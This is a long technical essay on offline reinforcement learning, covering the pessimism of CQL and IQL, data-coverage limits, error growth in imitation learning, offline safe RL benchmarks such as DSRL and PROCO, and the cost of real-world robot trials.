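CQL undervalues good but unusual actions. In the theorem, the penalty at each step is proportional to the average of π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1, where β(a|s) is how often the behaviour policy took the action in that state. This average is 1 for a policy that always takes an action the operators chose half the time, and 99 if they chose it 1% of the time. Because the penalty depends on the percentage and not the count, an action with 10,000 examples in a million records is penalised as heavily as one with ten examples in a thousand, unless the designer lowers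 α, even though 10,000 examples are plenty to judge an action by. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found a related weakness on two simulated walking robots, where CQL's performance fell as the share of random behaviour in a mixture of random and expert data rose.

*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) avoids evaluating unrecorded actions. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum over actions with a function V(s) fitted only to the values of recorded actions. If u = Q(s, a) − V(s), the loss is τu² when u is positive and (1 − τ)u² when it is negative. At τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the recorded actions, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best one. The Q function then learns from the target r + γV(s′), and the policy copies the recorded actions, with more weight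 on those whose Q is well above V.

For a state where the recorded actions have values of either 0 or 10, V comes out as follows.

| τ | V if half the records show the good action | V if 1% of the records show it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 5 |

Benefiting from rare good actions therefore requires a high τ, but this also makes the fit depend on a few records, any of which may have a high value by mistake. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that setting τ too high reduced IQL's total return by 16.2% in its tests. Even with perfect estimates, V cannot exceed the value of the best action that the behaviour policy sometimes takes.

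All these methods deal mainly with unfamiliar actions. Kumar and colleagues note that value learning never asks about unfamiliar states during training, because every next state in a target comes from a record. The policy can still reach such states once it runs. A pessimistic policy might change the water temperature only slightly from what the operators would have chosen, hour after hour, and end the day with the building in a condition that the logs don't contain. (Limits on what the plant may do raise a further difficulty, because a well-run plant leaves few records of breaking them.)

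### What coverage guarantees

In a small, fully predictable system, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so one record of it is enough. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that one can then evaluate a policy without error, whatever the reward, if and only if the policy uses only recorded combinations of state and action. Their restricted form of Q-learning finds the best such policy. Starting from any recorded state, this policy does at least as well as the operators, and it may do better by combining good parts of different days. The guarantee requires only that each next state in the records also appears as the start of another record, unless the task ends there, whereas ordinary Q-learning needs examples of every possible action for its guarantee.

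When results are partly random, one record is no longer enough. The error in an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so 10,000 examples give an error one tenth as large as 100 do. If a policy has a C of 50, its worst-covered choice appears about one fiftieth as often in the records as it would in records of the policy's own behaviour, so getting the same number of examples of that choice takes about 50 times as many records.

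If the logs leave out a setting that could be the best one, no algorithm can guarantee a choice close to the best. Suppose the logs contain only setting A, which earns 0, and nobody has tried setting B. In one possible plant B earns 10, and in another it earns −10. Both plants would have produced identical logs, so any learner must choose B with the same probability p in both. Compared with the best choice, it loses 10(1 − p) on average in the first plant and 10p in the second. At least one of these losses is 5 or more, however many records of setting A the logs contain.

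This bound also applies to pessimistic learners. A pessimistic learner sets p to 0, so it may miss a gain of 10, but it never does worse than the operators did. Pessimism is usually the right choice when safety is the reason for working offline. It also means that guaranteeing a policy no worse than the existing controller is much easier than guaranteeing a nearly optimal one.

A little coverage may not be enough either. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy task called a combination lock, which has a row of states with two buttons each. The correct button moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. An agent pressing buttons at random has some chance of reaching every state, but gets through a 20-step lock in about one attempt in a million. A thousand recorded attempts would probably contain almost nothing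 beyond the tenth step, and any learner would have to guess the rest. Each extra step doubles the number of random attempts needed to get through the lock.

### Copying an expert

Imitation learning has no value function to maximize, so it avoids this kind of overestimation, but it can fail in unfamiliar states. For example, an expert driver's records may show how to drive in the middle of the lane but not how to recover after drifting toward the kerb.

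Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly this can go. Suppose that a task lasts T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the copy picks a different action from the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. Over the whole task, the chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the copy somewhere unfamiliar and it never recovers, which costs at most 1 on each of the T steps. The extra cost is therefore at most

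Tε × T = T²ε

For an error rate of one in 1,000 and a task of 100 steps, the bound allows an extra cost of 10, whereas one might expect only 0.1 mistakes per run. The bound grows with the square of the task's length, so it allows 40 for a task twice as long. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do show this quadratic growth.

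Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy called DAgger. The copy runs the system, the expert gives the right action for each state the copy reaches, and the copy trains again on all the data so far. After enough rounds, the extra loss grows only as uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. On a system where the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. But DAgger needs a partially trained policy to act on the system. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, where crashes do no real damage.

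For over a decade, researchers saw the quadratic growth as a reason to prefer such interactive methods. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that training on records alone can often avoid this growth, with a small change to the usual method. The network outputs a probability for each action, and training minimises the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action.

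The analysis counts whole runs instead of steps. Until their first disagreement, the copy and the expert pass through the same states, so the chance that a run contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. If that chance is 1%, the copy can lose at most 1% of the highest possible total reward, R, however long the task is. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same state, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability 1 − δ the loss is at most

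8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded runs and |Π| is the number of policies that the learner chooses from. The length of the task does not appear. If every step can earn reward, R grows in proportion to length and so does the loss. If the reward comes only for finishing, length makes no difference.

The result requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy, which may not hold if the expert sees something that the sensors miss. It also requires the learner to use the same network at every step, as is normal in practice. If the learner has a separate policy for each step, there is more to learn in a longer task and the quadratic growth returns. Quadratic growth can also return when the expert's choices are partly random and every step earns reward. Ross and Bagnell's bound remains correct because it describes what can follow from a given error rate, whereas Foster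 and colleagues ask how much error remains after n demonstrations.

Continuous actions cause a more serious difficulty. A copy of a continuous control will differ slightly from the expert at almost every step, for example by setting the water to 7.01°C instead of 7.00°C. The chance that a run contains a disagreement is then practically 100%, so the bound is of no use to an engineer. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, for some systems, the error in use is larger than the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows at least as fast as 1.05 to the power of the number of steps, up to a ceiling. Growth at that rate gives a factor of about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

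Surprisingly, these systems are stable, meaning they return to rest after a disturbance, both when left alone and under the expert's control. The proof uses two possible systems that fit the records equally well, but the corrections that steady one destabilise the other. Any policy that copies the expert well makes one of the two unstable. Sending no commands would be safe in both but would copy the expert poorly. In a simulation of one such system, sending random commands or none at all eventually gave better results than every learned policy.

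Simchowitz and colleagues' result also covers offline reinforcement learning, because it concerns the form of the finished policy, not how the learner found it. It applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current state, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. Other kinds of policy can avoid the problem, such as those that use *action chunking*, committing to several commands at a time without looking at the state in between, and diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise and can represent more complicated random choices. But if the system is unstable when left alone, no method that uses only the expert's runs can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

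Varied data can also prevent this failure. If the expert's runs are spread out enough, ordinary copying works, even on a system that only the expert's control keeps stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem as proof that a better learning procedure alone is not enough, and studies chunking and more exploratory demonstrations as remedies. Exploratory demonstrations can add to H_data, the harm done in gathering the records.

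The loss can grow exponentially in the worst case, but this does not always happen. Foster and colleagues trained copies of an expert on a simulated two-legged walker, which has continuous actions, and found that the loss did not grow with the length of the walk. An engineer with a new plant and a year of logs can't easily tell whether the loss will grow exponentially, because the error on the logs would look equally small either way.

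### Larger data sets and longer tasks

Larger data sets might ease all of these problems, and they clearly help when they add new situations or more examples of rare ones. Park and colleagues tested what happens when coverage is already good and data are almost unlimited. They generated up to a billion steps of simulated experience for each of four long tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. In one task, a robot arm moves several cubes in sequence. In two others, it solves button puzzles, and in the last, a humanoid robot travels through a large maze. They also removed goals that might take the policy outside the data and replaced camera images with exact measurements.

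Even so, none of the four standard methods tested, which included IQL and an imitation method, solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the cubes. Success rates often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. Enlarging one method's networks about 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, improved its results on some tasks, but it still did not master them, and each of those runs took eight days.

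Park and colleagues attribute such failures to the length of the tasks. Each update builds on an estimate of what comes next, so errors accumulate backwards from the end of the task. They tested this on combination locks of up to 4,096 steps, using data that covered every state and both buttons evenly. The standard method got worse quickly as the lock grew longer, and its value estimates were least accurate in the states furthest from the goal. A variant that looked 64 steps ahead at a time did much better. Both methods fitted their own training targets about equally well, so the difference would not have been visible from training error alone.

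Looking further ahead works because it uses more real rewards and fewer estimates. The target becomes the sum of the next n recorded rewards plus γⁿ times the estimated value n steps later. In the example with five actions, n = 64 reduces the limit of the bias from 115 to about 1.3. But the n recorded actions have to be nearly as good as the best ones, since the method no longer looks for improvements within those n steps.

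Park and colleagues combined this idea with a two-level policy in a method called SHARSA. The upper level picks an intermediate goal that the data suggest is reachable, and the lower level copies the recorded way of getting there. Only SHARSA and a close variant made real progress on all four tasks, though no method mastered them all, and in some cases more data made performance worse. This is fairly strong evidence that data alone does not solve the problem for the standard methods. Other approaches might do better, particularly those that learn a model of the system, which Park and colleagues did not test.

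Real logs also differ from Park and colleagues' simulated data because people often act on information that nobody records. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holidays, so a learner that doesn't know about holidays may conclude that higher prices increase sales. The same could happen at the cooling plant if operators ran the pumps harder whenever they expected a crowd in the restaurants. In the logs, hard pumping would coincide with high energy use, and a learner would overestimate the saving from slower pumps. More years of the same logs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

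Shao's remedy is to use something that changes the action but has no other effect on the outcome. Fuel costs change ticket prices without changing how many people want to fly, so price changes due to fuel show the true effect of price on sales. A plant may have no such source of variation. Its owner could vary the pump speed at random, but that would mean experimenting on the live plant.

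## Learning what is dangerous from records with few accidents

A policy trained on records has to learn what is dangerous from those records, and a well-run plant provides few examples. Suppose a server room has a temperature limit of 27°C, and in three years of logs the air never went above 24°C. The logs show that the operators' settings were safe, but not how slowly the fans can run on a hot day before the air passes 27°C.

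The limit is in the manual, but the logs don't show which actions lead past it or how early breaking it becomes unavoidable. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls a state *safe but infeasible* if it meets the limit now but will inevitably break it within a few steps. A room at 24°C whose fans have stopped could be one, if it will pass the temperature limit before the fans can restart. Robot records contain such states when people stop the robot just before it hits something. The last recorded position is free of collisions, although momentum would have carried the robot into the obstacle.

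Records with many violations would fill the gap, but someone has to risk harm to produce them. Overheating the room on purpose to get them would add to H_data, the harm done in gathering records.

### Rewards, costs and the more dangerous error

Researchers usually express a safety limit through a *cost* for each step, here 1 if the air is above 27°C and 0 otherwise. If R is the total reward in an episode and C the total cost, the policy should

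maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ κ

where E means the average over episodes and κ is the limit. *Offline safe reinforcement learning* tries to solve this problem from a fixed set of records.

To predict costs, the learner fits a *cost value function*, Q_c(s, a), which works like Q but adds up future costs under the policy π instead of rewards. The training target for each record is

c + γ Q_c(s′, π(s′))

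Because each target includes the estimated cost from the next state onward, a recorded violation raises the estimated cost of the steps that led to it. The policy then chooses actions with a high Q − λQ_c. A common method raises the penalty weight λ while the estimated cost is over the limit and lowers it otherwise.

In the server-room logs, every c is 0. A function that outputs 0 for every state and action fits these targets with zero training error. The penalty is then 0 for any value of λ, so the policy could still switch off the fans to save energy.

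Underestimating cost is worse than overestimating it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that κ is 5 and the policy has three settings to choose from.

| Setting | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 14 | 9 |
| C | 7 | 1 |

The right choice is A. If the learner overestimates A's cost as 6, it chooses C and gives up 3 units of reward. If it underestimates B's cost as 3, it chooses B and incurs nearly twice the permitted cost. Training also tends to favor actions whose costs are underestimated, just as it favors those whose rewards are overestimated. A pessimistic learner therefore has to raise its cost estimates for unfamiliar actions while lowering its reward estimates. Lowering both would make those actions look safe.

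### The DSRL benchmark and tighter limits

For years researchers had no public data sets for comparing such methods. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) provided DSRL, a collection covering 38 tasks in three simulators, in which robots move around obstacles or keep to speed limits and cars drive in traffic. They trained policies online under a range of cost limits, saved the episodes, and removed many that had almost the same reward and cost as others, which left over 75,000. These episodes contain many violations because a simulated crash hurts no one, so the benchmark poorly represents logs from three years of careful operation.

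The limits were also fairly loose. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that DSRL evaluations allow a total cost of 10, 20 or 40 per episode in two of the simulators and 20, 40 or 80 in the third. Most methods still often exceeded them. Liu and colleagues present results for 23 representative tasks, averaged over the three limits. A policy that copied all the records exceeded the limit on 17 tasks. A policy that copied only the episodes within the limit exceeded it on 4, but earned less reward. A transformer that takes the desired reward and cost as inputs exceeded it on 10.

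The other four methods, three of them based on Q-learning, each failed on 12 to 16 tasks. One of these, CPQ, treats unrecorded actions as unsafe. It incurred 12.5 times the permitted cost on a task where a simulated car presses buttons, but on the driving tasks it incurred almost no cost and earned almost no reward. Liu and colleagues attribute both the unsafe and the overly cautious behavior to inaccurate cost estimates.

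Newer methods do better under much tighter limits. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine reward and cost into one number,

r′ = r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ)

and train an ordinary offline algorithm on it. ("Online" in the title refers to the repeated adjustment of λ during training, which involves no live interaction.) After every ten training updates, the software draws a new λ from five values between 0 and 5. It gradually favours the values that give the current policy the lowest estimated score. These are the large ones if the policy is over the limit and the small ones if it is under.

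With γ = 0.99, κ = 5 and λ = 5, a safe step with a reward of 1 scores 1.25, while a step with the same reward and a cost of 1 scores −3.75. With λ = 0, both score 1.

This method kept its average cost per episode within a limit of 5 on all eight tasks tested. The next best methods did so on six, and copying only the safe episodes, the most reliable approach in 2023, did so on one. With a limit of 10, the new method succeeded on six of seven further tasks.

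When Chemingui and colleagues lowered the maximum λ from 5 to 2, the costs on three of the eight tasks rose to between 7 and 13 times the limit. They found this by running the policies in a simulator. The owner of a real plant would have to use the logs to choose the maximum or risk a live trial.

### What an average limit leaves unprotected

One of those eight successes includes a training run that exceeded the cost limit. On a task where a simulated drone flies between two boundaries, the average cost was 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18 over three training runs. Since costs can't be negative, these figures are possible only if two runs had almost no cost and the third had about twice the limit. An owner who trained only one policy might therefore get one that exceeds the limit.

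A policy that crashes in one drive out of 20 can still meet a limit on the average over episodes. Counting violations within an episode also ignores their severity, since 20 five-minute readings above 27°C count as 20 whether the air was at 27.1°C or 45°C.

Xue and colleagues use a stricter formulation that requires a total cost of zero, but their tests count a policy as safe if its average cost is 10 or less per episode. Another safeguard is to report the worst results separately. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) does this by giving the average cost of the worst 20% of runs.

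### Records with the accidents removed

Xue and colleagues deleted all the unsafe data from the records for 17 simulated tasks. Six existing methods then each met the safety limit on between 0 and 3 tasks. Plain copying failed on all 17, although everything it copied was safe. Deleting a collision leaves the approach to it in the records, and a policy can copy that approach. Copying is also inexact. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) notes that a policy fitted only to safe records may still give some probability to actions outside them, so it does not strictly guarantee safety when it runs.

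Xue and colleagues' method, PROCO, brings in knowledge from outside the records.

1. A developer describes the safety limit in words. A language model turns the description into a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the real limit.
2. The software checks that this function flags all of 100 known unsafe samples without flagging too many or too few of the safe records. If the function fails, the language model tries again.
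3. Several neural networks learn from the records what follows each action.
4. Starting from recorded states, the software uses these networks to compute short imagined futures, and keeps those that reach a violation.
5. A value function learns from them which states lead to a violation whatever the policy does. An existing offline algorithm uses it to judge safety, but still learns about reward from the real records.

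For the server room, the strict cost function might count any temperature above 25.5°C as a violation. If the networks predict that a room at 24°C with stopped fans will reach 25°C and then 26°C, two steps are enough to mark the starting state as infeasible. With the true limit of 27°C, the networks would have to predict further ahead, and errors grow with each step.

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing methods. The number of tasks on which they met the limit rose from 2 to 8, from 1 to 12 and from 0 to 15. Safety was expensive, though. For the method that reached 15, the average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14 on a scale set by the lowest and highest returns in the data. (Some of the earlier reward came from breaking the limit.)

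This is good evidence that a written description of danger can replace many records of accidents. However, the networks in step 3 learn mostly or entirely from safe states, so they have to extrapolate to unsafe ones, where accuracy matters most. On the navigation tasks, where the robots' movements were harder to predict, longer imagined futures made the policies less safe. The check in step 2 also requires 100 unsafe samples, and safety was poor without the checking and feedback.

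*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) also relies on outside knowledge, namely which states are safe and which are unsafe. The method uses this knowledge and the records to build a *shield*, which restricts the policy to actions that are provably safe with high probability. In experiments, the shield improved both average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce.

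### A few examples of what to avoid

Sometimes nobody can write down the safety limit, but people can recognise dangerous behaviour. Burnwal and colleagues assume a large set of successful episodes that vary in safety and are not labelled for it, plus a small set of successful but dangerous ones, such as recordings of drivers running red lights.

Their method learns a cost for each step by comparing whole episodes. If the predicted costs of a dangerous episode and an ordinary one add up to C_N and C_U, the model gives the dangerous one a probability of

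exp(C_N) / (exp(C_N) + exp(C_U))

of being the costlier. Totals of 3 and 1 give 88%. Training raises this probability over many pairs, so steps that occur mainly in the dangerous episodes acquire high costs. The method then fits a cost value function to these learned costs, and trains a policy to copy the large set while avoiding actions with a high estimated future cost.

Burnwal and colleagues used 50 dangerous episodes for each of six simulated tasks, and their policies were about as safe as those of a method that had the true costs and rewards. On one task, they reduced the number of dangerous episodes to as few as 5, and the results gradually worsened.

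In a harder test, the dangerous episodes also earned little reward, and none of the methods compared learned to behave safely on either of the two tasks. A robot can earn a low reward by standing still, circling or heading in any wrong direction, so a small set of examples contains few of each kind of failure. Burnwal and colleagues warn that a policy may not learn to avoid bad behaviour that is missing from the examples. The method therefore suits recurring accidents much better than new kinds of accident.

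### Staying where the records are

A policy may not need to learn where danger begins, as long as it stays where the operators have already been. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that pessimistic algorithms can do this even when the rewards are wrong. In records of a simulated one-legged robot that hops forward until it falls or reaches 1,000 steps, they replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards.

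In one data set, the policy that generated the records stayed upright for 457 steps on average. Policies trained on those records with ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, stayed upright for 808 steps with the true rewards, almost exactly 1,000 with all rewards set to zero, and 998 with reversed rewards, which penalise staying upright.

This happens because pessimism acts as a hidden safety constraint. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the constrained problem above, with a cost of 1 for any combination of state and action outside the records. If γ is 0.99 and the learner values leaving the records at −200, staying within them is better even if every step earns −1, because those rewards add up to −100 after discounting. A learner that only copies the records does not look ahead in this way, so a sequence of familiar actions can still take it somewhere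 unfamiliar.

For the policy to be safe, every recorded state must be safe, and some policy must be able to stay within those states indefinitely. Li and colleagues therefore deleted the final step of each episode that ended in a fall. Otherwise, lying on the ground would have been a recorded state, and a policy could have stayed within the records by falling over.

When the rewards are wrong, staying within the records does not always lead to good performance. It did for the hopping robot, because its longest episodes were also its best. On a running robot whose episodes all lasted 1,000 steps, learners with wrong rewards usually did about as well as the recorded behaviour or a copy of it, at best. More varied records help a learner with the right reward, but they can worsen performance with a wrong one, because they offer more ways to stay within the records while doing the task badly.

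The effect also depends on the algorithm. On a two-legged walker, CQL with zero rewards stayed up for only 105 steps, compared with 840 for the recorded policy. It did little better with the true rewards when the data contained no falls, so unstable training was probably part of the problem.

Li and colleagues also tried the idea on 16 DSRL tasks, deleting every step with a cost and running ATAC on the rest. ATAC met a cost limit of about 34 per episode on nine tasks, while the best specialised method for each task in the 2023 benchmark met its limit on seven. This is impressive for an algorithm with no safety component, but the limit was loose. ATAC's lowest cost on any task was about 17, so it would have exceeded Xue and colleagues' limit of 10 on all 12 tasks that the two studies share.

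All the experiments described here with cost limits or wrong rewards used simulators. Liu and colleagues asked for real-world data sets, and Chemingui and colleagues left real applications to future work. In the server room, a pessimistic policy would probably keep the air below 24°C, as the operators did. This would be safe if the policy stayed within the logged conditions, but the owner would miss any energy savings from letting the room reach 25 or 26°C.

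## The argument from the cost of repeated real-world trials

Kumar's second claim is that training on the real system, even when safe, can be too expensive and take too long if it occupies a robot and the person supervising it for months. The argument has four premises.

1. An online learner needs many trials.
2. Real trials run no faster than real time, and they use up equipment, staff and supervision.
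3. Each new task or change of design starts the count again.
4. Developers can train on the same records as often as they like.

Kumar (2019), in *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning*, argued that online methods need a large new data set for every experiment, while driving, robotics and games already have plenty of recorded data. Training on these records therefore reduces the need for repeated trials.

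The argument is incomplete, because someone had to act in the real world to produce the records. Training on those records saves money only if they already exist, if several projects share them, or if collecting them takes fewer or cheaper trials than online learning would.

### What one trial costs

The cost of an episode is roughly

c = (t + s) × (w + e + y) + b

where t is the length of the episode and s the time needed to reset the scene afterwards. The hourly costs are w for staff, e for equipment and its wear, and y for lost output. The last term, b, is the average cost of breakages per episode.

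In an invented example, a robot's task takes two minutes, and a person then needs one minute to put the objects back. The person costs $60 an hour and the robot $10, no output is lost, and the robot breaks a $1,500 gripper once in every 1,000 episodes. Each episode takes 0.05 hours, so it costs 0.05 × $70 + $1.50, or $5. If the robot could reset the scene by itself in the same minute, with nobody watching, the cost would fall to $2.

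Robotics equipment has become much cheaper. In *Building a robotics research setup that lives next to my desk*, Plappert (2026) describes assembling an industrial-grade arm, two cameras and remote controls for under €5,000, excluding tax and computing. The tabletop robot he had worked with at OpenAI around 2019 cost roughly ten times as much. The cost of staff time has not fallen in the same way, so it now makes up a larger share of the total cost.

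Live trials have different costs at a cooling plant. Nothing has to be reset, and the plant has to run anyway, so a trial costs only the difference from normal operation. Luo and colleagues' controller used less energy than the hand-written rules even while it was learning, so its trials saved electricity, though the engineers' time still cost money. The scarce resource is calendar time, because data on hot afternoons can be collected only in summer. A robotics laboratory can collect data faster by buying more arms, but the owner of a shopping complex can't speed up trials by buying another complex.

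When trials involve people, the participants can lose patience before the money runs out. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses phone apps that learn when to send someone a health prompt. Badly timed prompts may annoy a user into deleting the app, which ends the trials with that user.

### Seven arms and 580,000 grasps

Learning to grasp objects can take hundreds of thousands of real-world trials. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained a network to pick unfamiliar objects out of a bin using a single camera. Seven robot arms made 580,000 attempts in about 800 robot hours over four months. Each arm ran for only about 114 hours, so the project took far longer than the robots' running time.

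Each attempt took much less staff time than it would have if someone had watched the robot full-time. The robot dropped whatever it had picked up, and software used the camera images to check whether the grasp had succeeded, so nobody had to label the results. Staff changed the objects every four hours during the working day and left the arms unattended at night and at weekends. The arms made about 725 attempts an hour.

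The project also casts doubt on the premise that each design change requires a new set of trials. Kalashnikov and colleagues used an off-policy algorithm, so each experiment could reuse data from the one before. They then compared five designs using only the stored grasps. A network given only the camera image succeeded in 53% of attempts. Adding the gripper's state raised this to 58%, and adding the gripper's height as well raised it to 70%. The other two designs changed the discount factor or added a small penalty for each step. Collecting 580,000 grasps for each of the five designs would have taken about 4,000 robot hours instead of 800, not counting testing.

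This saving is real, but it comes from storing data, which an online learner can also do. The stored grasps also came partly from live learning. A crude script that succeeded 15 to 30% of the time made the first attempts, and the learned policy took over data collection once it reached a 50% success rate. The best policy trained only on the stored grasps succeeded in 87% of tests, and another 28,000 live grasps, or about 39 robot hours at the same rate, raised this to 96%.

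### Records from safe scripts

Most tests of offline reinforcement learning for robots have used simulators, with data from half-trained or deliberately noisy policies. In *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022) objected that nobody would want to collect such data on a real robot, since a main reason for working offline is to avoid running half-trained policies. They expected real-world data to come from competent, careful behaviour.

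Zhou and colleagues therefore wrote a script for each of four tasks on a standard robot arm. The arm had to reach a given position, slide a heavy glass lid across a table, lift the lid, or pick it up and place it on a chopping board. The scripts produced about 3,000 episodes, most of them successful. The researchers then trained policies by imitation and by three offline reinforcement learning methods, IQL, AWAC and MOReL. IQL learns values only for recorded actions. AWAC also learns a value function but keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. MOReL fits a model of the robot and trains the policy in that model.

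An episode's score is the highest reward reached during it. These averages are for policies that each learned from records of their own task, using the best settings found for each method.

| Task | Script that made the records | Imitation | Best offline reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.960 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Slide | 0.819 | 0.681 | 0.767 |
| Lift | 0.948 | 0.823 | 0.880 |
| Pick and place | 0.875 | 0.818 | 0.750 |

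IQL did better than imitation learning at sliding and lifting, did worse at pick-and-place, and tied with it at reaching. No learned policy in the table matched the script's average. A laboratory that needed only these four tasks would have done better to keep using its scripts than to train a policy.

The offline reinforcement learning policies were more useful than the imitation policy beyond the original tasks. The goal was fixed in all the sliding records. When Zhou and colleagues moved the goal along paths of different shapes, the offline reinforcement learning policies followed most of them, while the imitation policy failed to complete the circle, the square and the figure 8.

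Reusing one task's records for another gave mixed results. Zhou and colleagues could compute the new task's reward for old episodes because cameras had tracked a tag on the lid. IQL scored 0.842 at picking and placing after training on sliding and lifting records, compared with 0.601 after training on the task's own records. At lifting, it scored only 0.258 with sliding records, compared with 0.880 with lifting records. Adding records could also lower a score, as when AWAC's lifting score fell from 0.899 to 0.728 after the picking and placing records joined the other two sets. Imitation usually got worse with records from other tasks, as expected of a method that copies the actions in its data. So developers can reuse records for another training run on the same task, but records from a different task may help or hurt, and developers can find out which only by running the robot.

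The whole study took over 800 robot hours and 270 hours of human labour. More than 3,500 of its episodes were tests of finished policies, more than the number recorded for training. Results on a real robot are noisy, so each policy needed at least 12 test episodes. Some policies crashed violently. The ratio of test to training episodes is probably high because a research study compares many more policies than an ordinary project would. Even so, counting only the trials saved in training would overstate the reduction in real-world trials.

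### Shared data sets and human demonstrations

Research groups can lower the cost per project by pooling records. Open X-Embodiment combines data from many institutions and types of robot. It holds about 2,000 hours of data, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, and its organisers put it together within a few months. Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, shared the testing as well, by letting other researchers run their trained policies remotely on real robots.

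Pooled data can be hard to use. Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) complain in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* that the quality of Open X-Embodiment varies widely and that its descriptions of tasks and actions are noisy. They released ABC-130K, the largest open data set made by *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot by remote control. It contains 134,806 episodes of a two-armed robot doing 195 tasks, such as folding boxes and taking credit cards out of wallets. The recordings total 3,553 hours, about 95 seconds per episode. DROID, a widely used data set from 86 environments, has about 500 hours, according to the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026).

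Other 2026 projects show how much teleoperation a single task takes. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark of 18 real-world tasks, used four operators so that the policies would not pick up one person's habits. *EgoSteer* (2026) covers 193 tasks for a robot that also learned from videos of people. *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026) covers one long task. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) covers mainly laundry.

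| Project | Episodes per task | Hours per task |
|---|---|---|
| *RoboDojo* | 100 | 1 |
| *EgoSteer* | about 300 | about 1 |
| Toilet cleaning | 250 | about 7 |
| Allshire and colleagues (average) | about 690 | about 18 |
| Household manipulation (average) | up to 2,700 | up to 44 |

These numbers are tiny next to 580,000 grasps. The tasks are different, so the comparison is loose, but there is a plain reason for the gap. A person already knows how to do the task and can show it from the first episode, whereas a trial-and-error learner spends most of its early episodes failing. (Fifty of the 250 toilet-cleaning episodes were not purely human. A policy trained on the first 200 controlled the robot, and the operator took over to correct it.)

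The largest collections are made without robots. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation in November 2025, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026 the company had over half a million hours, which it used to train its next model, GEN-1. The initial training used recordings of people wearing low-cost devices and no robot data. Generalist then needed about one hour of robot data for each new task, and GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on average, compared with 19% for models trained from scratch. This is the best case for sharing records, since the collection effort per task keeps falling as the number of tasks grows. But GEN-1's later training also included reinforcement learning from its own experience, so its success can't be attributed to the records alone.

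### A budget for one task

Take the robot whose episodes cost $5 each. Suppose that an online learner needs 20,000 episodes to learn a task. Training on records needs 10,000 recorded episodes, plus 800 test episodes to choose and check the policy. (All these numbers are invented, and computing is left out.)

| Plan | Calculation | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Online learning | 20,000 × $5 | $100,000 |
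| Records collected for one task | (10,000 + 800) × $5 | $54,000 |
| Records shared by five tasks | (10,000 / 5 + 800) × $5 | $14,000 |
| Records that already exist | 800 × $5 | $4,000 |
| Three collections because coverage is poor | (30,000 + 800) × $5 | $154,000 |

The saving on a single task is less than half, and a second data collection would eliminate it by raising the total to $104,000, more than online learning costs. The large savings come from sharing records or using existing ones, and when the records are free, only the test episodes cost money.

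At current prices, $5 seems about right for an episode with a human operator. Chinese firms charge 500 to 1,000 yuan (about $75 to $150) for an hour of teleoperation, according to *具身数采隐性账本高昂*, a news report by Yu Yan (喻琰, 2026) on the hidden costs of robot data. At that rate, a 95-second episode would cost $2 to $4 before labelling and storage.

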